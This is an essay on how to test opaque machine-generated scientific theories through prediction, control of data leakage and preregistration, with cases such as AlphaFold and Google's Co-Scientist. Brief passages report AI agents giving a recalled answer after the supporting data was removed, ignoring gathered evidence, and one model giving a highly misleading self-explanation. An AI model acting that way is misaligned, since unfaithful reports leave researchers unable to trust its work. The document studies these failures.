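# Testing machine-generated scientific theories by prediction, replication and consilience

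## What scientists cannot see in a machine-generated theory

A machine-generated theory is a general claim about nature, or a model that embodies one, produced mainly by an AI system. Such theories predate the current wave of AI. DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. BACON, by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, rediscovered known laws by searching measurements for constant ratios and products, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

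A theory, or the process that produced it, is opaque when people cannot follow the steps from its inputs to its conclusions. A chemist could follow each step DENDRAL took as it generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and rejected the ones that did not match. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts DENDRAL with today's agents built on large language models, whose steps to a conclusion people largely cannot examine.

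Scientists can still test an opaque theory from outside, though they developed the methods for theories they could read. They can compare its predictions with later results or ask another laboratory to repeat the experiments. They can also check for what the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called consilience, when a theory formed to explain one class of facts also explains another.

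### Three forms of machine-generated theory

Some machine-generated theories are trained networks that only predict. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, and a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Any general claim about proteins that it embodies is encoded in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can extract it from them. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi repeats a comparison by a group of protein scientists, who say that using AlphaFold is like skipping to the last scene of a film and seeing the ending without knowing how it came about. AlphaFold is not entirely opaque, however. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out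 that its designers built in the biological knowledge that parts of a protein that lie close together in space have correlated histories of mutation.

Other theories are equations or programs that anyone can read but that arrive without a derivation. The usual method is symbolic regression, in which software searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a formula that fits the data. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) contains an instructive failure. Symbolic regression on the gravitational forces implied by one fine-tuned network returned

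F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)

where r is the distance between planet and star and m₂ is the mass of the star. Newton's law has F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Nothing in the machine's formula is hidden, and a physicist needs no experiment to distrust it: the planet's mass m₁ is missing, and a heavier star would pull less. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that symbolic regression done in a single step often yields long, physically meaningless expressions, which then generalise poorly.

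A theory can also be a hypothesis stated in words. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents Theorizer, a system that drew on 13,744 papers to write 2,856 theories. Each contains one or more laws, with a statement of scope and a list of supporting evidence. This form looks most like ordinary science, but the reasons given for a law may not be what led the system to produce it.

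In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents biological datasets with questions to answer, then secretly removed or reversed the evidence. In one run, they asked which gene identifies endothelial cells after deleting the correct answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer. Across 18 questions, Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time with no data at all. Only 41% of their runs both gave the right answer and responded properly when the evidence was missing or pointed elsewhere. On ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless labels, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but they often relied on recall when the gene names were familiar.

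A model's stated reasons are some evidence of how it reached a theory, but they are not a record of the process. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a language model produces its self-explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and need not involve whatever produced that answer. Still, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the self-explanations of every model studied helped other models predict its behaviour, though the paper also records a highly misleading explanation from Claude Opus 4.5.

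### Opaque theories and opaque processes

Scientists may be unable to understand a machine-generated theory itself, or only the process that produced it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe programs from Krenn's research that design physics experiments no human physicist had found. Physicists usually need weeks to work out why a design works, as they did with a new way to entangle photons in 2017. Once they understand the design, it hardly matters how the program found it. AlphaFold is the reverse case because DeepMind published its training procedure but the trained model is still unreadable.

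Philosophers distinguish several kinds of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) survey in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. For Paul Humphreys, a simulation is opaque when most of its steps cannot be inspected directly. Eric Winsberg, writing about climate models, was concerned with modellers who do not fully understand why a model succeeds in some respects and fails in others. Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of the code that carries it out, and of the particular run, with its hardware and input data. Secrecy can also make a black box. This kind is the least worrying for a tester because a company could remove it by publishing, for example, its list of training data, whereas no disclosure can supply a derivation that does not exist.

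Scientists can also read a theory without being able to make scientific sense of it. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean grasping a model's structure and "explainability" to mean being able to connect that structure with what the field already knows. Scientists can grasp the structure of the nested-sine formula for gravity, but they can't connect it with known physics.

Some tools explain a network's output afterwards by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that such an explanation describes the model and cannot by itself show how the phenomenon is structured, even when the model is reliable and the explanation faithful. It can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, but these need outside support.

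Scientists would have less need to see how a machine produced a theory if they could assume the process was sound. Ríos-García and colleagues studied more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the reasoning traces, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The exact rates are out of date because the models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, are all well behind current ones. But Zhang and Li still found the weakness in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6.

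### What inspection gives a tester

A physicist who sets out to test Newton's law of gravitation can read the law and its history first. That kind of inspection normally supplies five things:

1. how predictions follow from the theory;
2. how many adjustable parts it has;
3. which data shaped it;
4. where it should stop holding;
5. which part to blame for a failure.

A derivation establishes what a theory predicts. Neural networks do reasonably well without one, because a network returns a definite output for every input, so nobody can dispute afterwards what it predicted. It is harder to establish what a hypothesis stated in words predicts. To evaluate Theorizer, Jansen and colleagues had a language model write out the predictions that each law implied. If such a prediction fails, the law may be wrong, or the language model may have inferred the wrong prediction from it.

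Adjustable parts matter because a flexible theory can fit almost anything. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it is informative when one passes close to twenty scattered measurements, whereas a polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass through any twenty points. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with four variables and a handful of parameters. A large network has millions of weights or more, and counting them does not show how much of that flexibility the training used. Equations from symbolic regression mislead in a different way, because a formula with three constants may have been selected from millions of candidates, and the formula does not show that this search took place.

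Testers who know what is in the training data can tell which evidence is use-novel, meaning that it played no part in building the theory. When the theory comes from a language model trained on a large share of the scientific literature, outsiders can rarely be sure which evidence is use-novel.

Physicists know that Newtonian mechanics fails near the speed of light, and why. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, fears that scientists working with opaque theories would lose the ability to know when a theory fails. A network's output does not show whether an input lies outside its training range, the kinds of cases and conditions that its training data cover. As a partial remedy, engineers who train a network to imitate an existing physical simulation with less computation can take the limits from the physics of the original. Theorizer also helps by attaching a scope to every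 law, although the scope is machine-generated too and needs its own test.

A failed prediction does not by itself show that a theory is wrong, because every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are claims outside the theory about, say, an instrument or a sample. King lists the ability to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment among the things that more autonomous AI scientists will need. A tester with a readable theory can vary one assumption at a time, inside the theory as well as outside it. When the theory is a network, the tester can still check the instrument and the sample, but after that can usually only keep the whole network or retrain it, which produces a new theory.

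Some purposes do not require scientists to see how a model works. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives the example of cancer genomics, where researchers can use an opaque model to classify even though its opacity prevents them from turning it into a mechanistic explanation.

### Likelihood ratios and severe tests

To say how much a check proves, one needs a measure. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the theory is true than if it is false:

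likelihood ratio = P(result, if the theory is true) / P(result, if the theory is false)

Suppose a theory predicts that a certain compound kills a certain bacterium. Because experiments sometimes fail, the test would come out positive only 90% of the time if the theory is true. If the compound belongs to a family of known antibiotics, 60% of which kill this bacterium, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If it belongs to a family in which only 3% do, the ratio is 0.9/0.03 = 30. A scientist who gave the theory a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to about 14% after a positive result in the first case, and to about 77% in the second.

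The experiment on the unpromising compound is a severe test, one that the theory would probably have failed if it were false. A false theory fails it 97% of the time, but fails the experiment on the antibiotic only 40% of the time. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959 in English) that a theory earns credit only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made the idea more precise by arguing that data support a claim to the extent that the procedure would very probably have found a worse fit if the claim were false. Mayo does not accept likelihood ratios as a full account of evidence, because they don't reflect how someone arrived at the hypothesis. This objection is serious for machine-generated theories, because a program that tries a million formulas and keeps the best will end with one that fits its data well, even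 if all million are false. The natural response is to compute the ratio only on evidence that the search did not use.

Opacity mainly makes it harder to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a prediction would succeed if the theory were false. Estimating this requires knowing how else the prediction could succeed. One way is leakage, where a model's training data or inputs contain information about the results it is later tested on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the result for the unpromising compound leaked, and that the prediction would then match it whether or not the theory were true. A false theory now succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.224, and a true one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The likelihood ratio drops from 30 to about 4, even though the laboratory experiment is the same.

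A high pass rate can mislead, because a cautious law's predictions tend to come true whether or not the law is right. When Jansen and colleagues set Theorizer to aim for accuracy, about 90% of the relevant evidence in later papers supported the predictions of the laws it wrote. When they set it to aim for novelty, the figure was 61%. The higher figure does not show that the laws written for accuracy passed a harder test.

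### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone came upon an idea (the context of discovery) from the grounds for accepting it (the context of justification). August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century German chemist, said that he got the idea of benzene as a ring from a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth, but the dream is not evidence that benzene has that structure.

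The philosopher Eamon Duede uses this distinction to argue that opacity need not harm scientific knowledge if scientists justify their conclusions by other means. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. Its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, which suggested a real connection. The mathematicians found the three geometric quantities that most affected its predictions, guessed a formula, corrected it against counterexamples and proved a theorem, and the proof does not depend on the network. In another case, a network forecast where aftershocks would occur far better than the best existing theory (0.85 against 0.583, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Researchers then found that three physical quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation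 in its forecasts. They could defend the resulting improvement to the theory on ordinary scientific grounds.

Mizrahi would let scientists use black boxes to discover ideas but not to justify them. Justification requires an answer to the question "how does it work?", and no one can answer that for a black box. "The computer said so" should therefore count for nothing, in keeping with the Royal Society's motto, "take nobody's word for it". Mizrahi would still have scientists test the machine's ideas by transparent methods rather than discard them, because rejecting an idea for its origin is also a fallacy.

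Duede and Mizrahi disagree less than they seem to. Duede accepts that a network's output, treated as a finding in its own right, would usually need the transparency it lacks, and both of Duede's cases end with something people can read. The case is harder when nobody extracts a readable theory and scientists rely on the network itself, as biologists do with AlphaFold. Mizrahi's rule looks too strict here, because biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. A good track record gives them some reason to believe the next prediction, at least when the next protein resembles the earlier ones.

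Computational reliabilism builds on that idea by holding that researchers may believe the output of an algorithm that gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they understand it. Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of this view for images of black holes, on the condition that other methods provide independent checks. Gambhir and colleagues reject it for discovery. They argue that a genuine discovery must be both interpretable and explainable, and that without explainability it is "just a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements".

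The working paper "Epistemic Vectors" makes the boldest claim, which is that an AI system's result can be new, resist every attempt to translate it into human reasoning, and still deserve trust if it passes outside checks such as reproducible experiments, confirmation by other models, or fit with established theory. The paper calls this "safe alienness". Its examples do not establish the claim. AlphaTensor produced algorithms for multiplying matrices and AlphaDev produced algorithms for sorting, and people can verify both kinds exactly, if necessary with a computer-checked proof. Of the paper's examples, only AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins join with DNA, RNA and small molecules, is an opaque theory about nature. Scientists testing such a theory must rely on outside checks without most of what they could learn by inspecting its reasoning, and a second model's agreement may add little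 if both models learned from the same molecular structures.

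## Novel predictions and the problem of training data

One of the oldest outside checks on a theory is whether it correctly predicts something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that Whewell and the astronomer John Herschel recommended this check in the nineteenth century because a clever theorist can adjust a hypothesis about unobservable things until it fits any set of known facts. Whewell even held that a theory must be true if it successfully predicts something surprising, because luck could never explain the success. Few philosophers would go that far now, but many accept predictivism, the view that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known results accommodation.

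Neural networks are an extreme case of accommodation, since training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. A tester therefore has to establish which results were not in the network's training data.

### What makes a prediction novel

Popper counted a prediction as novel if nobody knew the result when the theorist constructed the theory, or if people expected the opposite. A tester can apply this temporal definition by knowing only the dates of the theory and the result. But the definition makes a theory's support depend on accidents of timing. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newtonian mechanics predicts, and general relativity gives the right rate. If they had measured the shift only after Einstein published, the theory would be no more likely to be true, but Popper's definition would count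 the measurement as a novel success only in that case.

In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar used Mercury to argue for what is now called use-novelty, the idea that a known fact can test a theory if it wasn't used to build it. On his account, Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build general relativity, so the orbit was a real test of the theory. John Worrall later based use-novelty on what a theory needs from the data rather than on what the theorist had in mind. For instance, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can work it out from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. Assuming light is a wave, those fringes support a value for the wavelength, but they don't support the wave theory itself. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that pattern supports both the value and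 the theory.

Alan Musgrave (1974) instead called a result novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not predict it. Mercury's orbit is novel for general relativity in this sense, because it does not follow straightforwardly from Newtonian mechanics.

Musgrave's definition suits opaque theories because a tester can apply it by comparing outputs, without knowing how anyone arrived at either theory. But it does not protect against memorised answers, because a model that had absorbed the result in training would also succeed where its rivals failed. Use-novelty does protect against them, but it requires knowing how the theory came about. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that this history is often opaque even for human theorists, who rarely report which facts they used. In principle, the history is easier to establish for a machine because its training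 data is recorded in a file.

### Does the order of theory and evidence matter?

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them much weight. John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis more credible. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he argued, it gains nothing from having come before the data.

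The best-known reply is a thought experiment in Maher's (1988) *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, then reports the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have made the same claim, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet the people Maher asked gave the first person's final prediction a probability of about one half, and the second person's a probability close to one. They took the successful predictions as evidence that the second person had a reliable method.

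Ten tosses are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose there is a prior chance of 1 in 1,000 that the predictor has a method that is always right, and that otherwise the predictor is guessing. A guesser gets ten calls right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten correct calls, therefore,

P(reliable method) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.51

The chance that the next call is right has risen from about 50% to about 75%. If someone only read back ten results, the chance that their method is reliable is still 1 in 1,000.

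Keynes could fairly answer that a reliable method is itself an independent reason to find a hypothesis credible, but observers may have to infer the method's reliability from its successes. Maher sees this in the reception of Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. The 1871 version covered 62 known elements, and Mendeleev described three more that should fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until gallium was discovered with the properties he had described, and then they became far more confident in the other two predictions. A 63rd element that merely fitted the table could hardly have made that difference. Historians still argue over the case, and Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that some of Mendeleev's predictions were wrong.

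Marc Lange altered the coin example to show that prediction does not always matter. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, people trust both speakers about the 100th toss, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that successful predictions help when observers would otherwise suspect that a hypothesis is an arbitrary list of unrelated claims. A trained network resembles Maher's random-looking sequence more than Lange's alternating one, since nobody can tell from the weights what connects its outputs.

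Worrall replies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the time-order itself matters. This seems right, but predictivists don't need to claim that time-order itself matters. Most now hold only that a successful prediction is a sign of some other good feature, which is enough to make the prediction useful to a tester who cannot observe that feature.

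### Overfitting and full knowledge

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that successful prediction often matters because it is evidence that a theory does not overfit. A theory overfits when it reproduces the random errors in its data as well as the underlying pattern, so it fits those data well but predicts new data badly. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

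In their example, a scientist named Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of a data set and accurately predicts the rest, while another, Annie Accommodator, builds a theory from the whole set. If both arrive at the same theory, there is no reason to trust it more when it comes from Penny. If outsiders have not seen either theory, Penny's success gives them some reason to believe that she did not overfit, and they have no comparable evidence about Annie.

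Outsiders who can see both theories have another option. The Akaike Information Criterion, a formula from statistics, estimates how well a model will predict new data by subtracting a penalty for flexibility from its fit to the old data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

A model's score is its log-probability minus k, the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one model has three parameters and a log-probability of −50, and another has ten parameters and a log-probability of −46. The second fits the data better, but its score is −56 and the first model's is −53, so the first should predict better. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once people know both scores, it no longer matters who predicted what.

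Douglas and Magnus doubt that such formulas can replace prediction. The criterion rests on assumptions that it provides no way to check. It also depends on how people count parameters. A theorist can make a flexible polynomial look like a one-parameter model by presenting all the other coefficients as fixed from the start. The criterion is even less useful for large neural networks, because their number of weights is a poor guide to their flexibility.

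The philosopher Roger White made a more general point in 2003 with an analogy to archery. Hitting a target is evidence of an archer's aim if the target was there before the shot, but not if someone painted it around the arrow afterwards. Similarly, a theory's fit to data it was not designed to fit is evidence that the theorist has a reliable way of arriving at true theories. Someone already "thoroughly familiar" with the theory and all the independent evidence for it has less to learn about the theorist's reliability. White thinks that even this person learns something, because nobody knows exactly how reliable scientific instruments and standards of evidence are.

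### The argument from opacity

White was describing an ideal observer. Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists are never in that position, and that novel predictions are valuable precisely because scientists have only a partial view of their own theories. People who test machine-generated theories usually see even less. This suggests an argument that novel predictions are worth more, not less, when a theory is opaque:

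1. A successful novel prediction is a sign that a theory has good features, such as not overfitting its data and coming from a reliable method.
2. This sign is worth less to people who can check for those features directly.
3. When a theory is opaque, people cannot check for them directly.
4. People can tell whether a prediction was novel.

All four claims are plausible, and all four are open to objection.

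A successful prediction may be a fluke. Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of planetary orbits, correctly gave the distances of Uranus and the asteroid belt, but astronomers then found Neptune far from where the formula put it. Douglas and Magnus say it was easy to think of the two successes as flukes because there was no explanation for them. A network's successes also lack an explanation that anyone can read, but testers can try a network on thousands of cases, far more than the two that Bode's law got right. They must also consider the number of models, because people will hear about the one that succeeds. If 1,000 groups each train a worthless model and test it on ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a 62% chance that at least one model gets all ten right.

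A separate objection is that new data have no special power to confirm. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, show where the idea that they do comes from. Take two rival formulas for a quantity z, each with three adjustable constants:

M: z = ax + by + c

N: z = dx + ey² + f

Three measurements, (x = 1, y = 2, z = 6), (2, 3, 8) and (2, 4, 12), fix all the constants in formulas M and N. Both formulas then fit perfectly, so if they were equally credible before, they still are. At x = 3 and y = 4, M gives 10 and N gives about 11.1. A fourth measurement of 10 refutes N, so only the new measurement distinguishes between them. If measurements contain random error, however, every measurement helps to set the constants and may also favour one formula over the other. Steele and Werndl conclude that, on a Bayesian view, use-novel data have no special status in general.

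They are right about the logic, but it is hard to apply to a large network. To work out how strongly the training data support one type of network over another, a tester would have to average the fit over every possible setting of the weights, counting each setting in proportion to its prior probability. That is easy with three constants, but it isn't feasible to do exactly with billions of weights. Testing the network on new cases is much simpler.

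Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to manipulate or invent data that confirm it. Nobody could have faked data to suit a hypothesis that came later. Dellsén does not deny that prediction has other advantages. The worry applies to a company that both builds a system and runs the experiments that test the system's predictions, and the obvious remedy is for someone else to run them.

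The claim that people with direct knowledge gain less from a prediction is easier to defend. White's point that they still gain something is consistent with it, because the argument requires only that they gain less than other people. The philosopher David Harker has asked why scientists who can't judge a theory directly should rely on its predictions rather than, say, its proposer's reputation. Douglas and Magnus answer that scientists earn their reputations partly through successful predictions. A new AI system has even less of a reputation apart from its track record.

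People may still be able to check an opaque theory for overfitting. Engineers routinely do this by holding back part of the data during training and testing the network on it. Douglas and Magnus borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, of a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can encode each training example and then fail on new echoes. An engineer can discover this without reading the network's weights. But the test works only because the held-back echoes are use-novel, so it is a kind of novel prediction rather than an alternative to it.

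The argument also assumes that people can tell whether a prediction was novel, and this is its weakest part. The machine's opacity makes novel predictions valuable, but it can also prevent testers from knowing whether a prediction is novel.

### What a small chance of leakage does

Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that the same evidence will turn up. This is dishonest because the scientist claims support that the theory does not have. When test results leak into a model's training data, its builders make the same false claim, though perhaps in good faith.

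Even a small chance of this matters a great deal. Return to the predictor who called ten tosses correctly, and add a 1% chance that the answers leaked beforehand:

| How the predictor makes the calls | Chance beforehand | Chance of ten correct calls | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable method | 0.1% | 1 | 8.4% |
| Leaked answers | 1% | 1 | 83.6% |
| Guessing | 98.9% | 1/1,024 | 8.1% |

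The probability that the method is reliable falls from about 51% to about 8%. A longer run of successes would not solve the problem. If the leak covered a thousand tosses, a thousand correct calls would rule out guessing, but leaked answers would still be ten times as likely as a reliable method. The probability that the method is reliable could therefore never rise above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Similarly, a benchmark with 10,000 questions offers no more protection than one with a hundred if the answers to all of them may have been in the training data.

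Ten further calls on tosses that nobody has yet made would settle the matter. A predictor who relied on leaked answers would have to guess, so ten more successes would raise the probability of a reliable method to about 99%. The date of a result can therefore matter a great deal in practice, even if Mill and Keynes were right that it has no importance in itself. Schindler, like Douglas and Magnus, reaches the same conclusion about human theories, arguing that when outsiders cannot tell which evidence a theorist used, they can at least be sure it did not include evidence that did not exist yet. In Schindler's survey of 492 scientists, most of the natural scientists preferred successes in predicting such evidence, though the social scientists did not.

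### Leakage in published research

Leakage is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists 17 fields in which researchers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. By 2024 their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures don't give the rate of leakage, because they include only errors that somebody looked for and found.

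Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. Researchers may fail to separate the training data from the test data, for instance by leaving duplicates in both or by using the whole data set to choose which variables to include. They may give the model an input that stands in for the answer, as when a model "predicts" high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs. Or they may use test cases that don't match the scientific claim, as when a model that is supposed to forecast the future has trained on data from after the events in its test.

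Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was civil war prediction. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in these papers, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

Later studies show how much leakage between training and test data can inflate a model's measured performance. In 2024 Judith Bernett and colleagues re-examined deep-learning models that predict from amino-acid sequences whether two proteins interact. Published accuracies were high, but the usual random split had put very similar proteins in both the training and the test sets. When the researchers removed the similarities, performance fell to chance. Also in 2024, Matthew Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately introduced leakage into models that predict people's traits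 from brain scans. Using the test data to help choose the inputs raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from about 0.01 to 0.48, although some other kinds of leakage made little difference.

The builders in these cases used a definite data set, so other researchers could check it and find the mistake. Such mistakes are much harder to find when a language model has been trained on a large share of the internet. Removing a paper from the training data does not remove the abstracts, reviews, talks and later articles that repeat its findings. Some systems can also search the web while they work, so they can find a result after training has ended. The agents still named PECAM1 when Zhang and Li had deleted it from the data, which shows how easily recall can be mistaken for analysis.

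Testers can avoid much of this problem by checking predictions against results that do not exist when the model makes them, especially if someone publicly records the predictions in advance. When new experiments are too slow or expensive, testers may settle for existing but unpublished results.

### The phage-satellite hypothesis

The best-known test of this second kind involved Google's Co-Scientist, a system of agents built on the language model Gemini that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had an unpublished answer to a question about how certain genes spread between bacteria. In early 2025 his group reported that the system had reached the same answer.

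The question was about phage satellites, which are stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to travel to other cells. A typical phage particle has a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds the DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the particle can enter. *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* (Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Penadés's group, reported that one type of satellite, the phage-inducible chromosomal island, occurs widely across bacteria. These islands can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance.

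One family of islands makes its own capsids but no tails. Penadés's group wanted to know how this family came to be in different species, including *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, when most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria. Their experiments, which were unpublished at the time, showed that the capsids join up with tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species, and that the resulting particles can inject the island's DNA into new kinds of bacteria.

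The researchers asked Co-Scientist how such islands could exist across bacterial species. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers gave it only minimal background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands interact with diverse phage tails to expand their host range. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to the computer that held the work, and Google said it did not. There is no good reason to think the result itself had leaked.

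However, much of the reasoning behind it was public. *Hijacking the Hijackers*, a 2019 paper on the islands in general, described them as travelling in particles made of phage proteins and moving at high rates within and between genera. *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, a 2022 review, stated that islands of this type use multiple phages as helpers. The most important paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, came from Penadés's own group in 2023. It announced the capsid-forming family and showed that its members need only tails from a phage. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given this paper to the system. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits."

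The remaining step was to go from the claim that these islands use phage tails to the claim that they use tails from many kinds of phage. This step was not trivial, since the group itself had missed it for some time. New Scientist reported that the researchers had assumed an island could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have done well partly because its instructions did not impose that assumption.

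The match is weaker evidence if someone without special ability would often have made the same guess. Suppose a good microbiologist, given the 2023 paper and the question, would put this hypothesis first one time in four. The match then has a likelihood ratio of at most 4 in favour of Co-Scientist being better than such a microbiologist at finding true hypotheses. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the ratio could be as high as 1,000. One in four is a guess, but researchers could measure the rate by giving the same material to microbiologists outside the group. The match is also a single case, chosen by people who already knew the answer, and Penadés is a co-author of Google's paper.

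The match is evidence about Co-Scientist, just as the correct calls in Maher's example are evidence about the predictor. It adds little to the case for the hypothesis, which rests on the laboratory experiments. It supports the claim that the system can usefully combine published findings into a hypothesis that experts had been slow to reach. It is much weaker evidence that the system can discover things the literature does not already strongly suggest.

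The same paper reports a less famous test whose answer nobody knew beforehand. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but had not yet shown laboratory evidence of doing so. Experts picked three of its top suggestions for testing. Two had little effect. The third, KIRA6, inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a line of non-leukaemic cells. Two other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more potent against the non-leukaemic cells than against those two lines. Co-Scientist itself rated the idea as only moderately novel, because researchers had already explored the same protein as a target in this disease. Still, the test results could not have leaked, because they did not exist when Co-Scientist made its suggestions. To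 calculate a likelihood ratio from one success in three, a tester would also need to know how often drugs that oncologists chose without the system would have done as well.

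## Preregistered predictions and blind trials

A result like the one on leukaemia cells is easier to interpret if the researchers decided beforehand what would count as a success and what they would compare it with. Preregistration means fixing and publicly recording a prediction and its scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. Scientists mostly preregister to stop themselves from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data. When a theory is opaque, preregistration can also make up for some of what testers would normally learn by reading it.

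### A procedure for opaque theories

Suppose a company has trained a network to predict which compounds kill a certain bacterium, and nobody can follow its reasoning. A test could go like this:

1. The company freezes the model and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string of characters that a standard program such as SHA-256 computes from the model's files. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The company can therefore keep the model secret and still prove later which version it tested. A frozen model cannot adjust to the new results, so testers have less need to know how many adjustable parts it has.
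2. The company publicly records the predictions, for instance the probability that each of 200 named compounds will kill the bacterium at a stated dose. This record replaces a derivation as proof of what the theory predicts. It should also list the kinds of compound for which the network is not meant to work, as a substitute for knowing where the theory should stop holding.
3. The tester fixes the scoring rule, including what would make an experiment invalid. If a known antibiotic also fails to kill the bacteria on a plate, for example, that plate doesn't count. This partly replaces knowing what to blame for a failure. It can separate a bad experiment from a bad prediction, but it cannot show which part of the network went wrong.
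4. The tester chooses a simple baseline to beat. If only 3% of the compounds kill the bacterium, a program that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time. People count a theory's adjustable parts to judge how easily it could succeed while false, and a baseline is a more direct way to estimate that.
5. The company states how many attempts it will make. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone could fingerprint all of them in secret and later reveal only the perfect one. The number of attempts makes up for something that even a count of adjustable parts would miss, which is how many candidates the company tried before it found a winner.
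6. Someone else holds the outcomes or collects them. This replaces knowledge of the training data, because the model cannot have learned from results that its makers never had. It also removes the opportunity, which worried Dellsén, for people to fake data that confirm their own predictions.
7. The tester reports every result. The failures begin to show where the theory stops holding.

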